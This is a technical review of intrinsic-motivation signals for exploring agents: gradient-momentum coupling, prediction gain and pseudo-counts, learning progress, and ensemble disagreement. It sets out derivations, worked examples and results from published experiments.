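Momentum, the averaging of gradients in m̂, helps separate a consistent trend from noise. If successive gradients agree, m̂ is as large as √v̂ and the update has size η. If they are pure noise, they mostly cancel, and the typical update is about 0.23η with Adam's usual setting, which gives each new gradient a weight of 0.1 in the average. Squared weight change is therefore about 19 times larger for a consistent trend than for noise. But most of each update comes from earlier observations, so an agent that has just left an informative room could still receive a reward for looking at a blank wall.

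A further problem is that a plain norm treats all weights alike. For independent weights whose beliefs keep a fixed width, the information gain is

½ Σ (Δwᵢ)² / σᵢ²

VIME's curvature-weighted update keeps the divisors σᵢ², but weight change omits them, so the size of the weight change depends on how the network represents a function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same. But the next gradient step would change the outgoing weights by ten times as much, making their contribution to the squared norm 100 times as large. Information gain would stay the same, provided the belief about the weights was rescaled to match.

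Linke et al. and McLeod et al. both add absolute changes instead of squares, which creates another difference. A thousand changes of 0.001 count as much as a single change of 1, although the squared norm of the single change is a thousand times larger.

### Gradient-momentum coupling

Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, turn the useful effect of momentum into a curiosity signal. They compare the gradient from a single observation with the direction in which the world model has recently been moving. For a network with d weights, the reward is

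r = (1/√d) Σ | gᵢ m̂ᵢ / sᵢ |

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the observation's prediction loss with respect to weight i, and m̂ᵢ is the running average of gradients from earlier batches. The divisor sᵢ is normally the running average of squared gradients, which prevents weights with large gradients from dominating the sum. Blad and colleagues set a lower limit on sᵢ, proportional to the weight's own average square, so that the score doesn't become very large when gradients are tiny. Because the score uses the absolute value, the agent is rewarded for an observation whether it reinforces the current trend or opposes it.

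An example with one network weight shows why noise should cancel. If the gradient is 3 at every step, the running average is also 3, the average square is 9, and the score is 3 × 3/9 = 1. If the gradient is instead +3 or −3 at random, the average square is still 9, but the running average is close to zero. The score then averages about 0.02 with the setting Blad and colleagues use, which gives each new gradient a weight of 0.001.

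Noise cancels only in the running average, though. Each new noisy observation still produces as large a gradient as before. In a shared network that has stopped improving, noisy observations therefore still score higher than ones the model predicts perfectly. Blad and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their first experiment, where the agent ended up visiting the noise-free group slightly less than the others.

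That experiment used an image classifier in place of a world model, and the agent chose which of four groups of images to train it on next. In the noise condition, the correct label was redrawn at random each time from one, two, three or four possibilities, depending on the group. In the fixed-label condition, each image kept one randomly assigned label, so the classifier could in principle memorise them all. The scores below are the area under the classifier's loss curve over 20 runs, relative to uniform sampling, so lower is better. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

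| Reward | Noise, MNIST | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Fixed labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Squared gradient norm | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Gradient-momentum coupling | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

Of these measures, the squared gradient norm is the closest to weight change with a fixed step. Noise affected it much less than it affected prediction loss, possibly because the gradient from a noisy label weakens as it passes back through the layers. Gradient-momentum coupling avoided the noise, but uniform sampling does too, and the coupling was at best 4% better than uniform sampling. With fixed labels, prediction loss did better on both datasets.

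The new signal changed the order in which the agent visited the groups. It favoured those whose loss was falling fastest, while prediction loss favoured those whose loss was highest. The size of the gradients was essential. When Blad and colleagues replaced the product with a cosine, which measures only whether the gradient and the momentum point the same way, the fixed-label scores rose to 5.30 and 4.64. The cosine still responds to any slight alignment that remains as the gradients shrink near the end of learning.

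The second experiment used a chain of two, three, four or six rooms with closed doors between them and a single reward in the last room. Blad and colleagues changed only the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's own reward, from prediction error to gradient-momentum coupling. Over 50 runs, the gap between the two versions grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms, the ordinary module was hardly better than no curiosity, while the modified one still solved the task. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it can't predict what a turn will reveal, and with the ordinary module it spent most of its steps turning.

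This is better evidence than the classifier results, because the unpredictability comes from the task itself. But both versions used the same reward weight, 0.0005, for signals in different units, so part of the gap may come from the strength of the bonus. The experiment also had no agent rewarded for plain weight change or for an estimate of information gain, so it doesn't show whether the momentum term caused the improvement or whether any measure based on the network's weights would have done as well.

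## What does prediction gain measure, and how close is it to information gain?

Weight change depends on how a network scales its weights, but prediction gain depends only on the predictions. The agent notes the probability that its model gives to an observation x, trains the model on x once, and then checks the probability again. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, call the second value the recoding probability. If ρ(x) is the probability before training and ρ′(x) the recoding probability,

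prediction gain = log ρ′(x) − log ρ(x)

Prediction gain is the fall in the surprisal of x after the model trains on x. If the model already predicted x well, its surprisal was low and can't fall much. A random observation can have high surprisal, but training on it reduces that surprisal very little if the model has seen so much of the same noise that one more sample hardly changes its predictions.

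Bellemare and colleagues apply the definition to a density model, which estimates how often each state occurs and ignores the agent's actions. The definition works equally well for a world model, with p(s′ | s, a) in place of ρ(x). The choice of model affects what the agent explores, because a density model, like random network distillation, measures how familiar a state is rather than what the agent knows about the consequences of its actions.

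### Pseudo-counts

Much of the theory of exploration uses visit counts, with a bonus that shrinks as the agent returns to a state. Counts are useless in a video game where almost every screen differs from all earlier ones, because nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues instead ask what count would explain the change in the model's prediction. They look for a pseudo-count N̂ and a total n̂ that satisfy

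ρ(x) = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′(x) = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(x) [1 − ρ′(x)] / [ρ′(x) − ρ(x)]

Suppose 3 of an agent's 10 observations were of a red room and the model predicts by frequency. Then ρ is 3/10, ρ′ is 4/11, and the formula returns 3, the true count. Now suppose a model that generalises gives a blue room a probability of 0.02 before the agent's first visit, because the room resembles the red one, and 0.05 afterwards. The pseudo-count before that visit is 0.63, although the true count is 0.

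Bellemare and colleagues checked this on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the number of crossings. But it was only a fraction of the true count, so pseudo-counts are better for comparing states than for counting actual visits.

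### The theorem

The link to information gain is a theorem about mixture models. A mixture model keeps a posterior over a set of candidate models and averages their predictions. If every candidate is "learning-positive", meaning that training on x never lowers the probability of x, then

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂

The proof is short when each candidate θ gives x a fixed probability p(x | θ). Let w be the posterior before the agent sees x, w′ the posterior after it sees x once, and w″ the posterior if it saw x a second time. Bayes' rule gives

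w′(θ) / w(θ) = p(x | θ) / ρ(x)

w″(θ) / w′(θ) = p(x | θ) / ρ′(x)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes p(x | θ) and leaves ρ′(x)/ρ(x) on the right. Taking logarithms and averaging over w′ then gives

prediction gain = KL(w′ ‖ w) + KL(w′ ‖ w″)

The first term is the information gain from x. The second, which can't be negative, is the distance between the agent's new beliefs and those it would hold if x happened again. If the candidates themselves learn, their average prediction gain is a third term, and the learning-positive condition keeps it from being negative.

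For the upper limit, the definition of the pseudo-count can be rearranged as

1/N̂ = (e^PG − 1) / (1 − ρ′)

where PG is the prediction gain. Since 1 − ρ′ is at most 1 and e^PG − 1 is at least PG, the right side is at least PG. For the red room, a model with Dirichlet counts of 3 for that room and 7 for everywhere else has an information gain of 0.108 nats, a prediction gain of 0.192 and a 1/N̂ of 0.333.

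The theorem requires exact Bayesian updates, which neural networks don't make. The upper limit also requires a countable set of states, so that ρ′ is a probability below 1. In a continuous space, ρ′ is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the units of measurement. For example, a reading from source A that equals the agent's best guess has a pseudo-count of 4.4, but measuring the same reading in a unit ten times as large changes the pseudo-count to −14.6. Bellemare and colleagues leave open whether pseudo-counts make sense in continuous spaces. Prediction gain doesn't depend on the units, because they cancel in the ratio of the two densities.

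In their game experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of about 1/√N̂ instead of prediction gain, partly because Kolter and Ng had proved that bonuses that shrink as fast as 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Within 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned to pass consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, at a time when most published agents scored close to zero. This result supports pseudo-counts more than it supports prediction gain.

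### Up to twice the information gain

For the three sources, write K again for the fraction of the error by which Bayes' rule moves the estimate, and z for the error divided by its expected standard deviation. The prediction gain from a reading is

−½ log(1 − K²) + z² K / (1 + K)

Under the agent's own predictions, z² averages 1.

| Source | K | Expected information gain (nats) | Expected prediction gain (nats) | Ratio |
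|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.477 | 1.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 1.82 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 | 2.00 |

The ratio tends to 2 as the gains become small. When the agent learns little from a reading, a second identical reading would move its beliefs about as far as the first did, so the two KL divergences in the proof are nearly equal. The ratio is closer to 1 when the agent learns a lot from the first reading, because the repeat would then add relatively little. The ratio also approaches 2 with counts. After ten pulls of the lever in each direction, the prediction gain from the next pull is 0.043 nats and the expected information gain is 0.022 nats.

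Both quantities rise with K in the Gaussian case, so an agent that always picks the source with the highest expected gain makes the same choices with either. The factor of two matters more when the agent adds the signal to a task reward, because with the same β, prediction gain gives curiosity up to twice as much weight late in learning as information gain does.

### Same data or new data

This close agreement depends on the Bayesian step size. Suppose the learner instead moves its estimate by a fixed fraction α of each error, as in the weight-change example. If it misses a reading by e, its error on that reading after training is (1 − α)e, so the squared error falls by α(2 − α)e². This drop is the squared prediction error times a constant, so the agent again gets a large reward for noise, even though partly memorising one reading doesn't help the learner predict the next.

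If we instead test the learner on a fresh reading from the same source, the expected fall in squared error is α(2 − α)t² − α²s². The first term grows with the learner's initial error, and the second subtracts the error added by fitting noise. The table uses α = 0.1.

| Source | Fall on the same reading | Fall on a fresh reading | Fresh reading, negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
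| B | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| C | 1.71 | −0.09 | 0.53 |

On fresh readings, even this crude learner ranks the sources correctly, but a single fresh reading is a very noisy test. For C, single measurements have a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of about 1.8.

Versions of learning progress differ mainly in which data they use for this test. In Schmidhuber's compression progress, the reward is the number of bits that the latest update saves in encoding the agent's whole history of observations. An update that improves one prediction and ruins many others therefore earns no reward, but computing the reward requires going through the entire history.

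Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner proposed a less demanding test in 2007, which doesn't need a copy of the old model. It divides the agent's experience into regions and compares the average error in a recent window with the average in an earlier one. The two windows contain different observations, so their noise doesn't cancel. With 50 readings in each window, the difference for source C has a standard deviation of about 2.5, while learning can reduce A's squared error by at most 1.

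Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do keep the old model. Their reward for a transition is

log p_now(s′ | s, a) − log p_old(s′ | s, a)

where the old model is the one from k updates earlier. The agent collects new transitions, computes the rewards, and only then trains on those transitions, so neither model has had a chance to memorise them. Averaged over the true outcomes, the reward can't exceed the KL divergence from the true transition probabilities to the old model's predictions. But it pays for what earlier training taught the agent about this kind of transition, not for what the transition itself teaches. If the agent enters a room unlike any it has seen, both models may predict equally badly and the discovery earns nothing until the agent trains on it and returns.

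In tests on simulated control tasks, this reward with k = 1 worked on CartPoleSwingup and HalfCheetah but faltered on the others. In MountainCar, the model converged so early that the reward was zero throughout. With k = 10, the reward did much worse on the control tasks. Plain surprisal was more reliable overall, which is less surprising given that the control tasks were deterministic, so there was no noise to inflate it. In the Atari game Bank Heist, where each action repeated for a random number of frames, learning progress had a small advantage. Agents using it reached high scores almost 20% sooner than an agent with no bonus, compared with 10% sooner for surprisal.

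In *World Discovery Models* (2019), Azar and colleagues define the reward for an observation as how much it reduces the model's loss on a later observation when it is included in the model's memory of the past. They show that this reward equals the difference between two information gains about the later observation, one from a sequence that includes the earlier observation and one from a sequence that omits it. The improvement comes from a change in the model's memory, not its weights. Static that has no effect on what comes next produces no reward, however hard it was to predict.

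*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards the agent for reducing the world model's cumulative prediction error, and uses a learned critic to make this reward tractable. The experiment uses a grid of 900 cells, half of which always show the same picture and half of which show random ones. The main measure is the model's error on the 450 learnable cells, which tests learning more directly than the number of cells visited.

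### When progress is negative

Information gain can't be negative, but all of these signals can be when the learner isn't Bayesian. A gradient step can overshoot, so that the model predicts an observation worse after training on it. Training on one room can also make a network forget another. An agent with Achiam and Sastry's reward is then penalized for returning to the forgotten room, even though it should go there. Negative rewards can also make dying attractive, because death ends the penalties. Achiam and Sastry therefore shift the bonuses in games where the agent can die, so that the average bonus is never negative.

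In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) encountered the overshooting problem when they replaced the simple density model of the earlier work with the neural network PixelCNN. They set negative prediction gains to zero. This is a natural fix, but it is risky when the measurements are noisy, because it keeps the positive errors and discards the negative ones. In the last column of the table, source C therefore earns more than twice as much reward as A. Clipping also removes the penalty for forgetting while keeping the reward for relearning, so an agent could in principle keep earning reward by alternating between two rooms.

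PixelCNN trained best with a constant learning rate, so its prediction gain never disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues made the bonus decay by multiplying the gain by a factor proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of model updates. Even so, their agent in Montezuma's Revenge routinely returned to one side of a room that held no reward. They consider this an advantage, because such places act as milestones on the way to new ones. But the signal was an inaccurate measure of learning, because the model had little left to learn about the room.

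The new model led to higher scores than the old one in 52 of 57 Atari games. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, with an average best score of 2,514 for the new model and 3,706 for the old one. On the hardest games, the bonus gave a significant benefit only when combined with a learning rule that used the full return from each episode, probably because the bonus fades before slower rules can pass it back to earlier actions.

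### Learning without gradient steps

Prediction gain requires a training step for every observation, and the step has to be small enough that the model doesn't memorise noise but large enough to show learning. In-context learners avoid this step because they adapt to new observations without changing their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues train a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on histories collected by acting randomly in many environments. If it has learned its task perfectly, its predictions in a new environment match those of exact Bayesian inference.

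They compare surprisal with two other rewards. One is prediction gain, which measures how much more probable the current observation would have been if the model had already included it in its evidence. The other is the total improvement in the predictions of all later observations when the current one is in the history instead of masked. This extends the reward in *World Discovery Models*, which uses a single later observation.

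The main theoretical result, proved by Elmoznino and colleagues, is that no reward computed from finitely many of the network's probabilities equals the expected information gain in every Markov decision process of the kind they consider. These are the probabilities that the network assigns to parts of the history, given other parts. Their proof uses a state that flips between 0 and 1 with an unknown probability θ at each step. Suppose one agent knows that θ is 0.25, while another thinks it equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.45. Both give the first flip a probability of 0.25, but the expected information gain about θ from observing that step is zero for the first agent and 0.119 nats for the second.

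A second step would distinguish these two agents, because only the second agent changes its prediction after seeing the first step. But for any finite number of steps, there are two priors that give identical predictions over all of them and still differ in expected information gain. A measure based only on those predictions therefore cannot exactly equal expected information gain in every environment. It could still be a good approximation, since the possible discrepancy in the flipping example shrinks as the number of steps grows.

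To compute prediction gain, the agent has to go back to the previous state and predict the current observation again, with that observation now part of the evidence. An in-context learner can't do this in general, because it predicts only what follows the latest state. It can compute the sum over later observations, but that sum is biased. Suppose a lift takes the agent to one of four floors at random, and the agent then looks around. Knowing the floor makes the next view easier to predict, which adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the sum on every ride, even if the agent knows exactly how the lift works. Elmoznino and colleagues show that leaving a gap before the later observations removes this bias only as both the gap and the number of later observations approach infinity.

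### Upper and lower bounds

These problems disappear if outcomes depend only on the action and θ, not on the current state. This is the setting of Bayesian experimental design, and the three sources are an example. To compute prediction gain here, the agent imagines repeating its last action and asks the network how likely the same outcome would be. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, on average,

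sum over later observations ≤ information gain ≤ prediction gain

The upper bound agrees with the theorem of Bellemare and colleagues. The lower bound falls short of the information gain because later observations may provide the same information. For the first reading from source A, whose expected information gain is 0.347 nats, the sum is 0.144 if the agent will take one more reading from A, 0.299 if it will take nine, and 0.342 if it will take 99. Prediction gain is 0.477 in every case. The sum approaches the information gain more slowly for noisy sources. With nine further readings, it reaches 86% of the information gain for A but only 49% for the noisier B.

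The two bounds converge differently. With enough later observations, the sum approaches the information gain of an early observation while there is still much to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that the excess of prediction gain over information gain disappears only as information gain itself does. In the Gaussian example, the ratio between the two moves away from 1.

They tested the rewards in three environments that fit this setting:

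- The first is an unknown smooth function on a square, drawn from a Gaussian process. The agent chooses where to measure it. The square is a checkerboard on which measurements are almost exact on half the tiles and very noisy on the others, with a noise variance of 5 against a prior variance of 1 for the function.
- The second is the code-breaking game Mastermind, with seven pegs, six colours and eight guesses. In a noisy version, one unknown colour in each game is "evil", and the game replaces it with a random colour before scoring the guess.
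- The third is Alchemy, where the agent has five steps to discover how potions transform stones. In its noisy version, one type of stone turns into a random one.

With the unknown function, prediction gain and the sum both did as well as training directly on the quality of the final predictions, while surprisal did worse than choosing locations at random. Without noise, surprisal did about as well as the others in Mastermind and was among the best in Alchemy. In the noisy versions of both games, surprisal did worse than random choice, while the other two rewards still did well, and the sum did best in noisy Alchemy.

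These results show that an in-context learner can replace gradient steps where the theory permits it. No test has an agent move through an environment, which is where the bias would appear. The test environments also came from the distribution that the network had trained on, so its prior was correct. In the noisy games, exact inference required too much computation, so Elmoznino and colleagues scored the agents with the same kind of learned network that supplied their rewards. They also warn that the network's predictions may become less accurate under a curious policy, because the network trains on random behaviour and a curious policy produces different histories.

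### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to ordinary networks and gradient steps. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, compares the current model's error with an estimate of what the previous model's error would have been:

1. The world model predicts the next observation, and the agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error, ε.
2. The agent stores the observation, the action and ε in a short queue, which holds about 100 entries.
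3. At each update, the world model trains on past transitions. A second network, g, trains on the queue to predict ε from the observation and action. The errors in the queue come from before the update, so g learns how well the previous model did.
4. The reward for a new transition is g(o, a) − ε, where o is the current observation and a the action.

The reward is positive if the model does better than its predecessor typically did in the same situation. If a source is pure noise, g learns the usual error and the reward averages zero, though individual rewards still vary. Their standard deviation is 2.2 for a single Gaussian reading but only about 0.05 for an image with 784 independently noisy pixels, so the method suits images better than single numbers.

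The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement. For a Bayesian learner that updates after every reading, the total expected reward from a source is log(1 + t²/s²), which is 0.69 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.001 for C. This total is exactly twice the expected information gain from the first reading, and it ranks the sources correctly. But without noise, the total has no limit. Reducing an error from 0.0001 to 0.00001 gives the same reward as reducing it from 1 to 0.1, so an agent could spend a long time improving predictions that are already good enough.

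Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Their theorem assumes that the log-likelihood of the data equals −c times the log of the mean squared error, plus a constant. It then proves that

reward ≥ information gain / c

and, under a further condition, that one is zero exactly when the other is. This puts an upper limit on information gain for a given reward, but it doesn't show that a higher reward means more information. A counterexample needs only two hypotheses and ten readings, for which c = 5:

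| Prior belief in the better hypothesis | Error of the worse hypothesis, relative to the better | Reward | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 100 times | 0.46 | 0.11 |

Both cases satisfy the theorem, but the second has a higher reward and about a fifth of the information gain. The agent in that case was already nearly sure of the answer, and its reward is high because the hypothesis it doubted turned out to be extremely bad.

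The algorithm also computes a different quantity from the one in the theorem. The theorem's first term averages over model parameters drawn from the prior, whereas g averages over recent outcomes with one set of parameters at a time. The theorem's second term is the error on data the model has already fitted, whereas the algorithm measures the error on a new transition before training on it.

A second theorem by Hou and colleagues is meant to show that g is necessary. The simpler alternative is to save the previous model and compare its error with the new model's on the same transition. They argue that this difference can be negative even when information gain is positive, because an earlier set of parameters might fit the data better than the new one. But they choose the new parameters to fit the data best, so no earlier set can fit better. Saving the previous model also has an advantage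 with noise. Once the model has fully learned a source, its old and new versions make nearly the same error on the same reading, so the difference is close to zero every time instead of only on average.

The method did perform well despite noise in Hou and colleagues' experiments, and the simplest explanation is that g learns to predict the size of the error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' predicted variance plays a similar role, but they subtract it from the error, so an unexpectedly large error earns a reward. Hou and colleagues subtract the error from the prediction, so the same error incurs a penalty.

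## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure?

Every version of learning progress requires the outcome of an action to compute a reward. An agent that trains several world models can compute a reward before it acts. Each model predicts the outcome of a possible action, and the spread of the predictions is the reward.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, define this reward as the variance of the predictions. If M models predict that action a in state s leads to μ₁, …, μ_M, and μ̄ is the average of these predictions, then

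r(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖²

Pathak and colleagues used an ensemble of five models, called members. Each started with different random weights and trained on its own random sample of the agent's experience. Where the agent has plenty of data, the members all learn to predict what happens, so their predictions agree. Where the agent has little data, the members extrapolate differently.

The idea comes from query by committee, a method that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992 for choosing which examples to label. Labels are expensive, so the learner trains a committee of models on the labels it has and requests a label for the example on which they disagree most. It can therefore estimate how informative a label would be before requesting it. A curious agent can likewise estimate how informative an action's outcome would be before acting, but it may first have to travel to the state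 where its models disagree.

Random outcomes should eventually stop earning a reward. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average outcome, so the members converge on the same prediction and their disagreement falls towards zero, even though each member's error stays as large as the noise. Disagreement should be measured as the variance of the predictions, because the variance of their squared errors can miss it. If two members predict 3 and −3 and the outcome is 0, both squared errors are 9, so the variance of the errors is zero although the predictions are far apart. Pathak and colleagues tried the variance of the squared errors as a reward in Atari games, and it did much worse than the variance of the predictions.

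### From variance to nats

Three approximations connect disagreement to information gain. The first treats the members as M samples from the posterior over θ, each with probability 1/M. The second assumes that outcomes scatter around each member's prediction with the same Gaussian noise, of variance s². The agent's overall prediction is then a mixture of M Gaussians, and

information gain = H(mixture) − ½ log(2πe s²)

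The entropy of the mixture has no closed form, so the third approximation replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This is called moment matching. If V is the disagreement, the variance of the mixture is V + s², which gives

information gain ≈ ½ log(1 + V/s²)

This is the exact formula for the three sources, with V in place of t². For other posteriors it gives too high a value, because a Gaussian has more entropy than any other distribution with the same variance.

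When V is much smaller than s², the right side is close to V/2s². Disagreement is therefore proportional to information gain only if it is small compared with the noise and the noise is equally strong everywhere. For an ensemble large enough that V matches t², the three sources give:

| Source | Disagreement V | Noise s² | ½ log(1 + V/s²) | V/2s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.500 |
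| B | 1 | 9 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| C | 0.01 | 9 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

Disagreement ranks C last, as it should, but like noise subtraction it can't tell A from B.

If the members have no prior, disagreement is higher for the noisier source. Suppose each member fits its estimate to its own 10 readings by least squares, which amounts to averaging them. The estimates then have variance s²/10, where s² is the source's noise variance. Disagreement is 0.1 for a source with noise variance 1 and 0.9 for one with noise variance 9, but the information gain from the next reading is ½ log(1.1), or 0.048 nats, for both.

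An agent that always sampled the source with the most disagreement would take nine readings from B for every one from A. It would turn to C after 99 readings from A and 891 from B, when its estimates of all three were equally accurate. Information gain led to equal numbers of readings from A and B in the long run, and squared weight change led to three from B for every one from A. The nine-to-one split suits an agent that wants its worst estimate to be as good as possible, although the agent spends most of its time on the noisiest source.

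### Tests with added noise

Pathak and colleagues first ran a handwritten-digit test like that of Mazzaglia and colleagues, with one predictable kind of transition and one random kind. As the ensemble members were trained on more pairs, their disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds, but prediction error still gave a higher reward for the random one.

They then used the maze in which Burda and colleagues had placed a TV that the agent could control. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal plus an intrinsic reward. Disagreement and prediction error did about equally well without the TV, but disagreement did better with it.

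The third test used Atari games with sticky actions, where, according to the paper, the game repeated the previous action half the time. Disagreement did better than earlier methods, although it started more slowly in Pong. It also did better than a version that replaced the ensemble with a single network and used dropout, measuring how much the network's predictions changed when random units were switched off. In the ordinary, nearly deterministic games, disagreement did about as well as prediction error or slightly better, so its resistance to noise did not seem to reduce its performance much.

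### What makes the members differ

The derivation treats the ensemble members as samples from the posterior, but in practice they are networks trained by gradient descent on much the same data. Their disagreement depends on what made them differ, and it doesn't measure the same thing for all the usual sources of difference.

Random initialisation is the simplest source of disagreement. In a model with one weight, its effect soon disappears. If two learners see the same readings in the same order and each moves its estimate 10% of the way to each reading, the gap between them shrinks by 10% per update. The variance between them falls to 12% of its initial value after 10 updates and to 0.003% after 50. Noise in the readings doesn't affect this decline, so disagreement in this case indicates only how many updates the learners have made.

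Large networks in an ensemble keep more of their initial differences, because many settings of the weights fit the same data but make different predictions elsewhere. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, found that random initialisation alone gave enough variety in a small discrete environment. Their three networks nearly always agreed about transitions in the training data and disagreed about others, so the signal mostly showed whether the agent had already tried a transition.

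Bootstrapping gives each member a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which makes disagreement depend on noise roughly as a posterior's spread does. If the members resample the same 10 readings from each source, the expected variance of their averages is 0.09 for the quieter source and 0.81 for the noisier one, slightly below the 0.1 and 0.9 expected if each member collected its own readings.

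Members may also disagree indefinitely because they receive data in different orders. If each member receives its own readings and moves its prediction 10% of the way to each one, the prediction keeps following the noise, like that of the fixed-step learner in the weight-change example. Disagreement about source C then settles at 0.47, so the agent keeps receiving a reward for a source it has almost fully learned.

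The number of members also limits how much information gain an ensemble can represent. If the posterior consists of M equally likely members, the most the agent can learn is which one is right, which is log M nats of information. That is 1.61 nats for five members and 3.47 for 32. Under the exact posterior, a first reading from a source with t² = 100 and s² = 1 provides 2.31 nats, and an ensemble needs at least 11 members to represent that much. The limit matters more when states have many dimensions. With 1,024 independent dimensions and disagreement equal to 1% of the noise variance in each, summing the one-dimensional formula over all dimensions gives 5.1 nats, over three times what five members can represent.

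Variance has no such ceiling, but its estimate is noisy when the ensemble has few members. For a single Gaussian prediction, the standard error of the sample variance is 71% of the true value with five members, 25% with 32 and 14% with 100. Averaging over many dimensions reduces this noise if their errors are not too strongly correlated.

Experiments also suggest that small ensembles can perform poorly. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) compares its own method with MAX, the method introduced in *Model-Based Active Exploration*. MAX did better with 16 or more models but fell well behind as the ensemble shrank. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains policies on a fixed dataset and uses an ensemble to represent uncertainty in long simulated rollouts. It uses 100 members and reports that five are inadequate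 because errors compound along the rollout.

### Gradients instead of trial and error

The agent can compute disagreement from the current state, the action and the members' weights alone, so it can differentiate this reward with respect to the action. When a signal depends on the outcome, the agent can't calculate how a slightly different action would have changed that outcome, so it has to find better actions by trial and error.

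For example, suppose two members predict that an action of size a will move an object by w₁a and w₂a. Their disagreement is (w₁ − w₂)²a²/4, and its derivative with respect to a is (w₁ − w₂)²a/2. The agent can therefore work out with a single calculation that a stronger push in the same direction would increase the reward, and by how much. A trial-and-error method would have to try several pushes and compare the results. Because a stronger push always increases the reward, an agent with no limit on a would be drawn to extreme actions, where both models may be badly wrong.

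Pathak and colleagues trained the policy directly on such gradients, alternating between updates to the world models and updates to the policy. They used only short horizons, because predicting images many steps ahead was too difficult. In the driving game Enduro, adding the gradients to an ordinary reinforcement learning method sped up learning.

Pathak and colleagues used the gradients mainly with a robot arm at a table. The robot chose a place to touch, an angle, and whether to push or grasp, which gave about 1.6 million possible actions. In a simulation with one object, they trained two policies on the disagreement reward, one with direct gradients and the other with REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method. The policy trained with direct gradients learned to touch the object about ten times faster.

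They then moved to a real arm with three objects in front of it at a time. After 700 training interactions, they tested the policy on objects it hadn't seen. It made contact in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a policy trained with REINFORCE on prediction error. Each test lasted only 80 steps, but that alone can't explain such large differences.

The two policies trained on the robot differed in both reward and optimiser, so the result doesn't show that disagreement is a better signal than prediction error. In the simulation, changing only the optimiser made a large difference. The policy trained on prediction error also had a far lower contact rate than random actions, which suggests that its training had failed altogether, and Pathak and colleagues themselves describe it as having collapsed. The experiment is better evidence that a differentiable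 signal makes learning practical on a real robot.

### Planning to disagree

An agent that can compute a reward before acting can also plan several steps ahead to get it. Shyam and colleagues call this active exploration, as opposed to reactive exploration. A reactive agent must first find something new by accident and then learn to return to it, by which time it may no longer be new.

MAX measures disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their entropies:

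u(s, a) = H( (1/M) Σ pₖ ) − (1/M) Σ H(pₖ)

Here pₖ is member k's distribution over the next state. The divergence is the information gain H(Y) − H(Y | θ), with the ensemble as the posterior. If two members both predict that a lever is equally likely to go left or right, the divergence is zero. If one is certain of left and the other of right, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the average prediction is the same.

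The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It trains every member on the agent's experience so far.
2. It sets up an imaginary environment that starts from the agent's current state. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen member supplies the next state, and the reward is u(s, a).
3. It finds a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible in the imaginary environment.
4. The agent takes an action from that policy in the real environment and adds the result to its experience.

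For continuous states, Shyam and colleagues avoid moment matching by replacing the Shannon entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −log ∫ p(x)² dx, because it has a closed form for a mixture of Gaussians. With a large ensemble and a Gaussian posterior, the resulting divergence is also ½ log(1 + t²/s²), so in principle it ranks A above B.

In their experiments, however, Shyam and colleagues mostly removed this advantage. In a deterministic environment, the predicted variances become tiny, and an agent could waste time matching them precisely. They therefore replaced each predicted variance with a weighted average of itself and a fixed upper limit, giving the limit 90% of the weight, which makes the signal close to plain disagreement. If the limit were 10, the noise variances of A and B would become 9.1 and 9.9, and the signal would be 0.052 nats for A and 0.048 nats for B.

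In one test, MAX explored a chain of 50 states in which the agent could move left or right, with the two actions swapped in about half the states. MAX had tried every transition after around 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had tried only about 40% of them after 60. In another version, the state at the left end was a trap that either held the agent or released it at random. MAX still explored the chain but took longer. The ensemble members' predictions depended on which random outcomes they had been trained on, so the members disagreed about the trap, which was next to the starting point.

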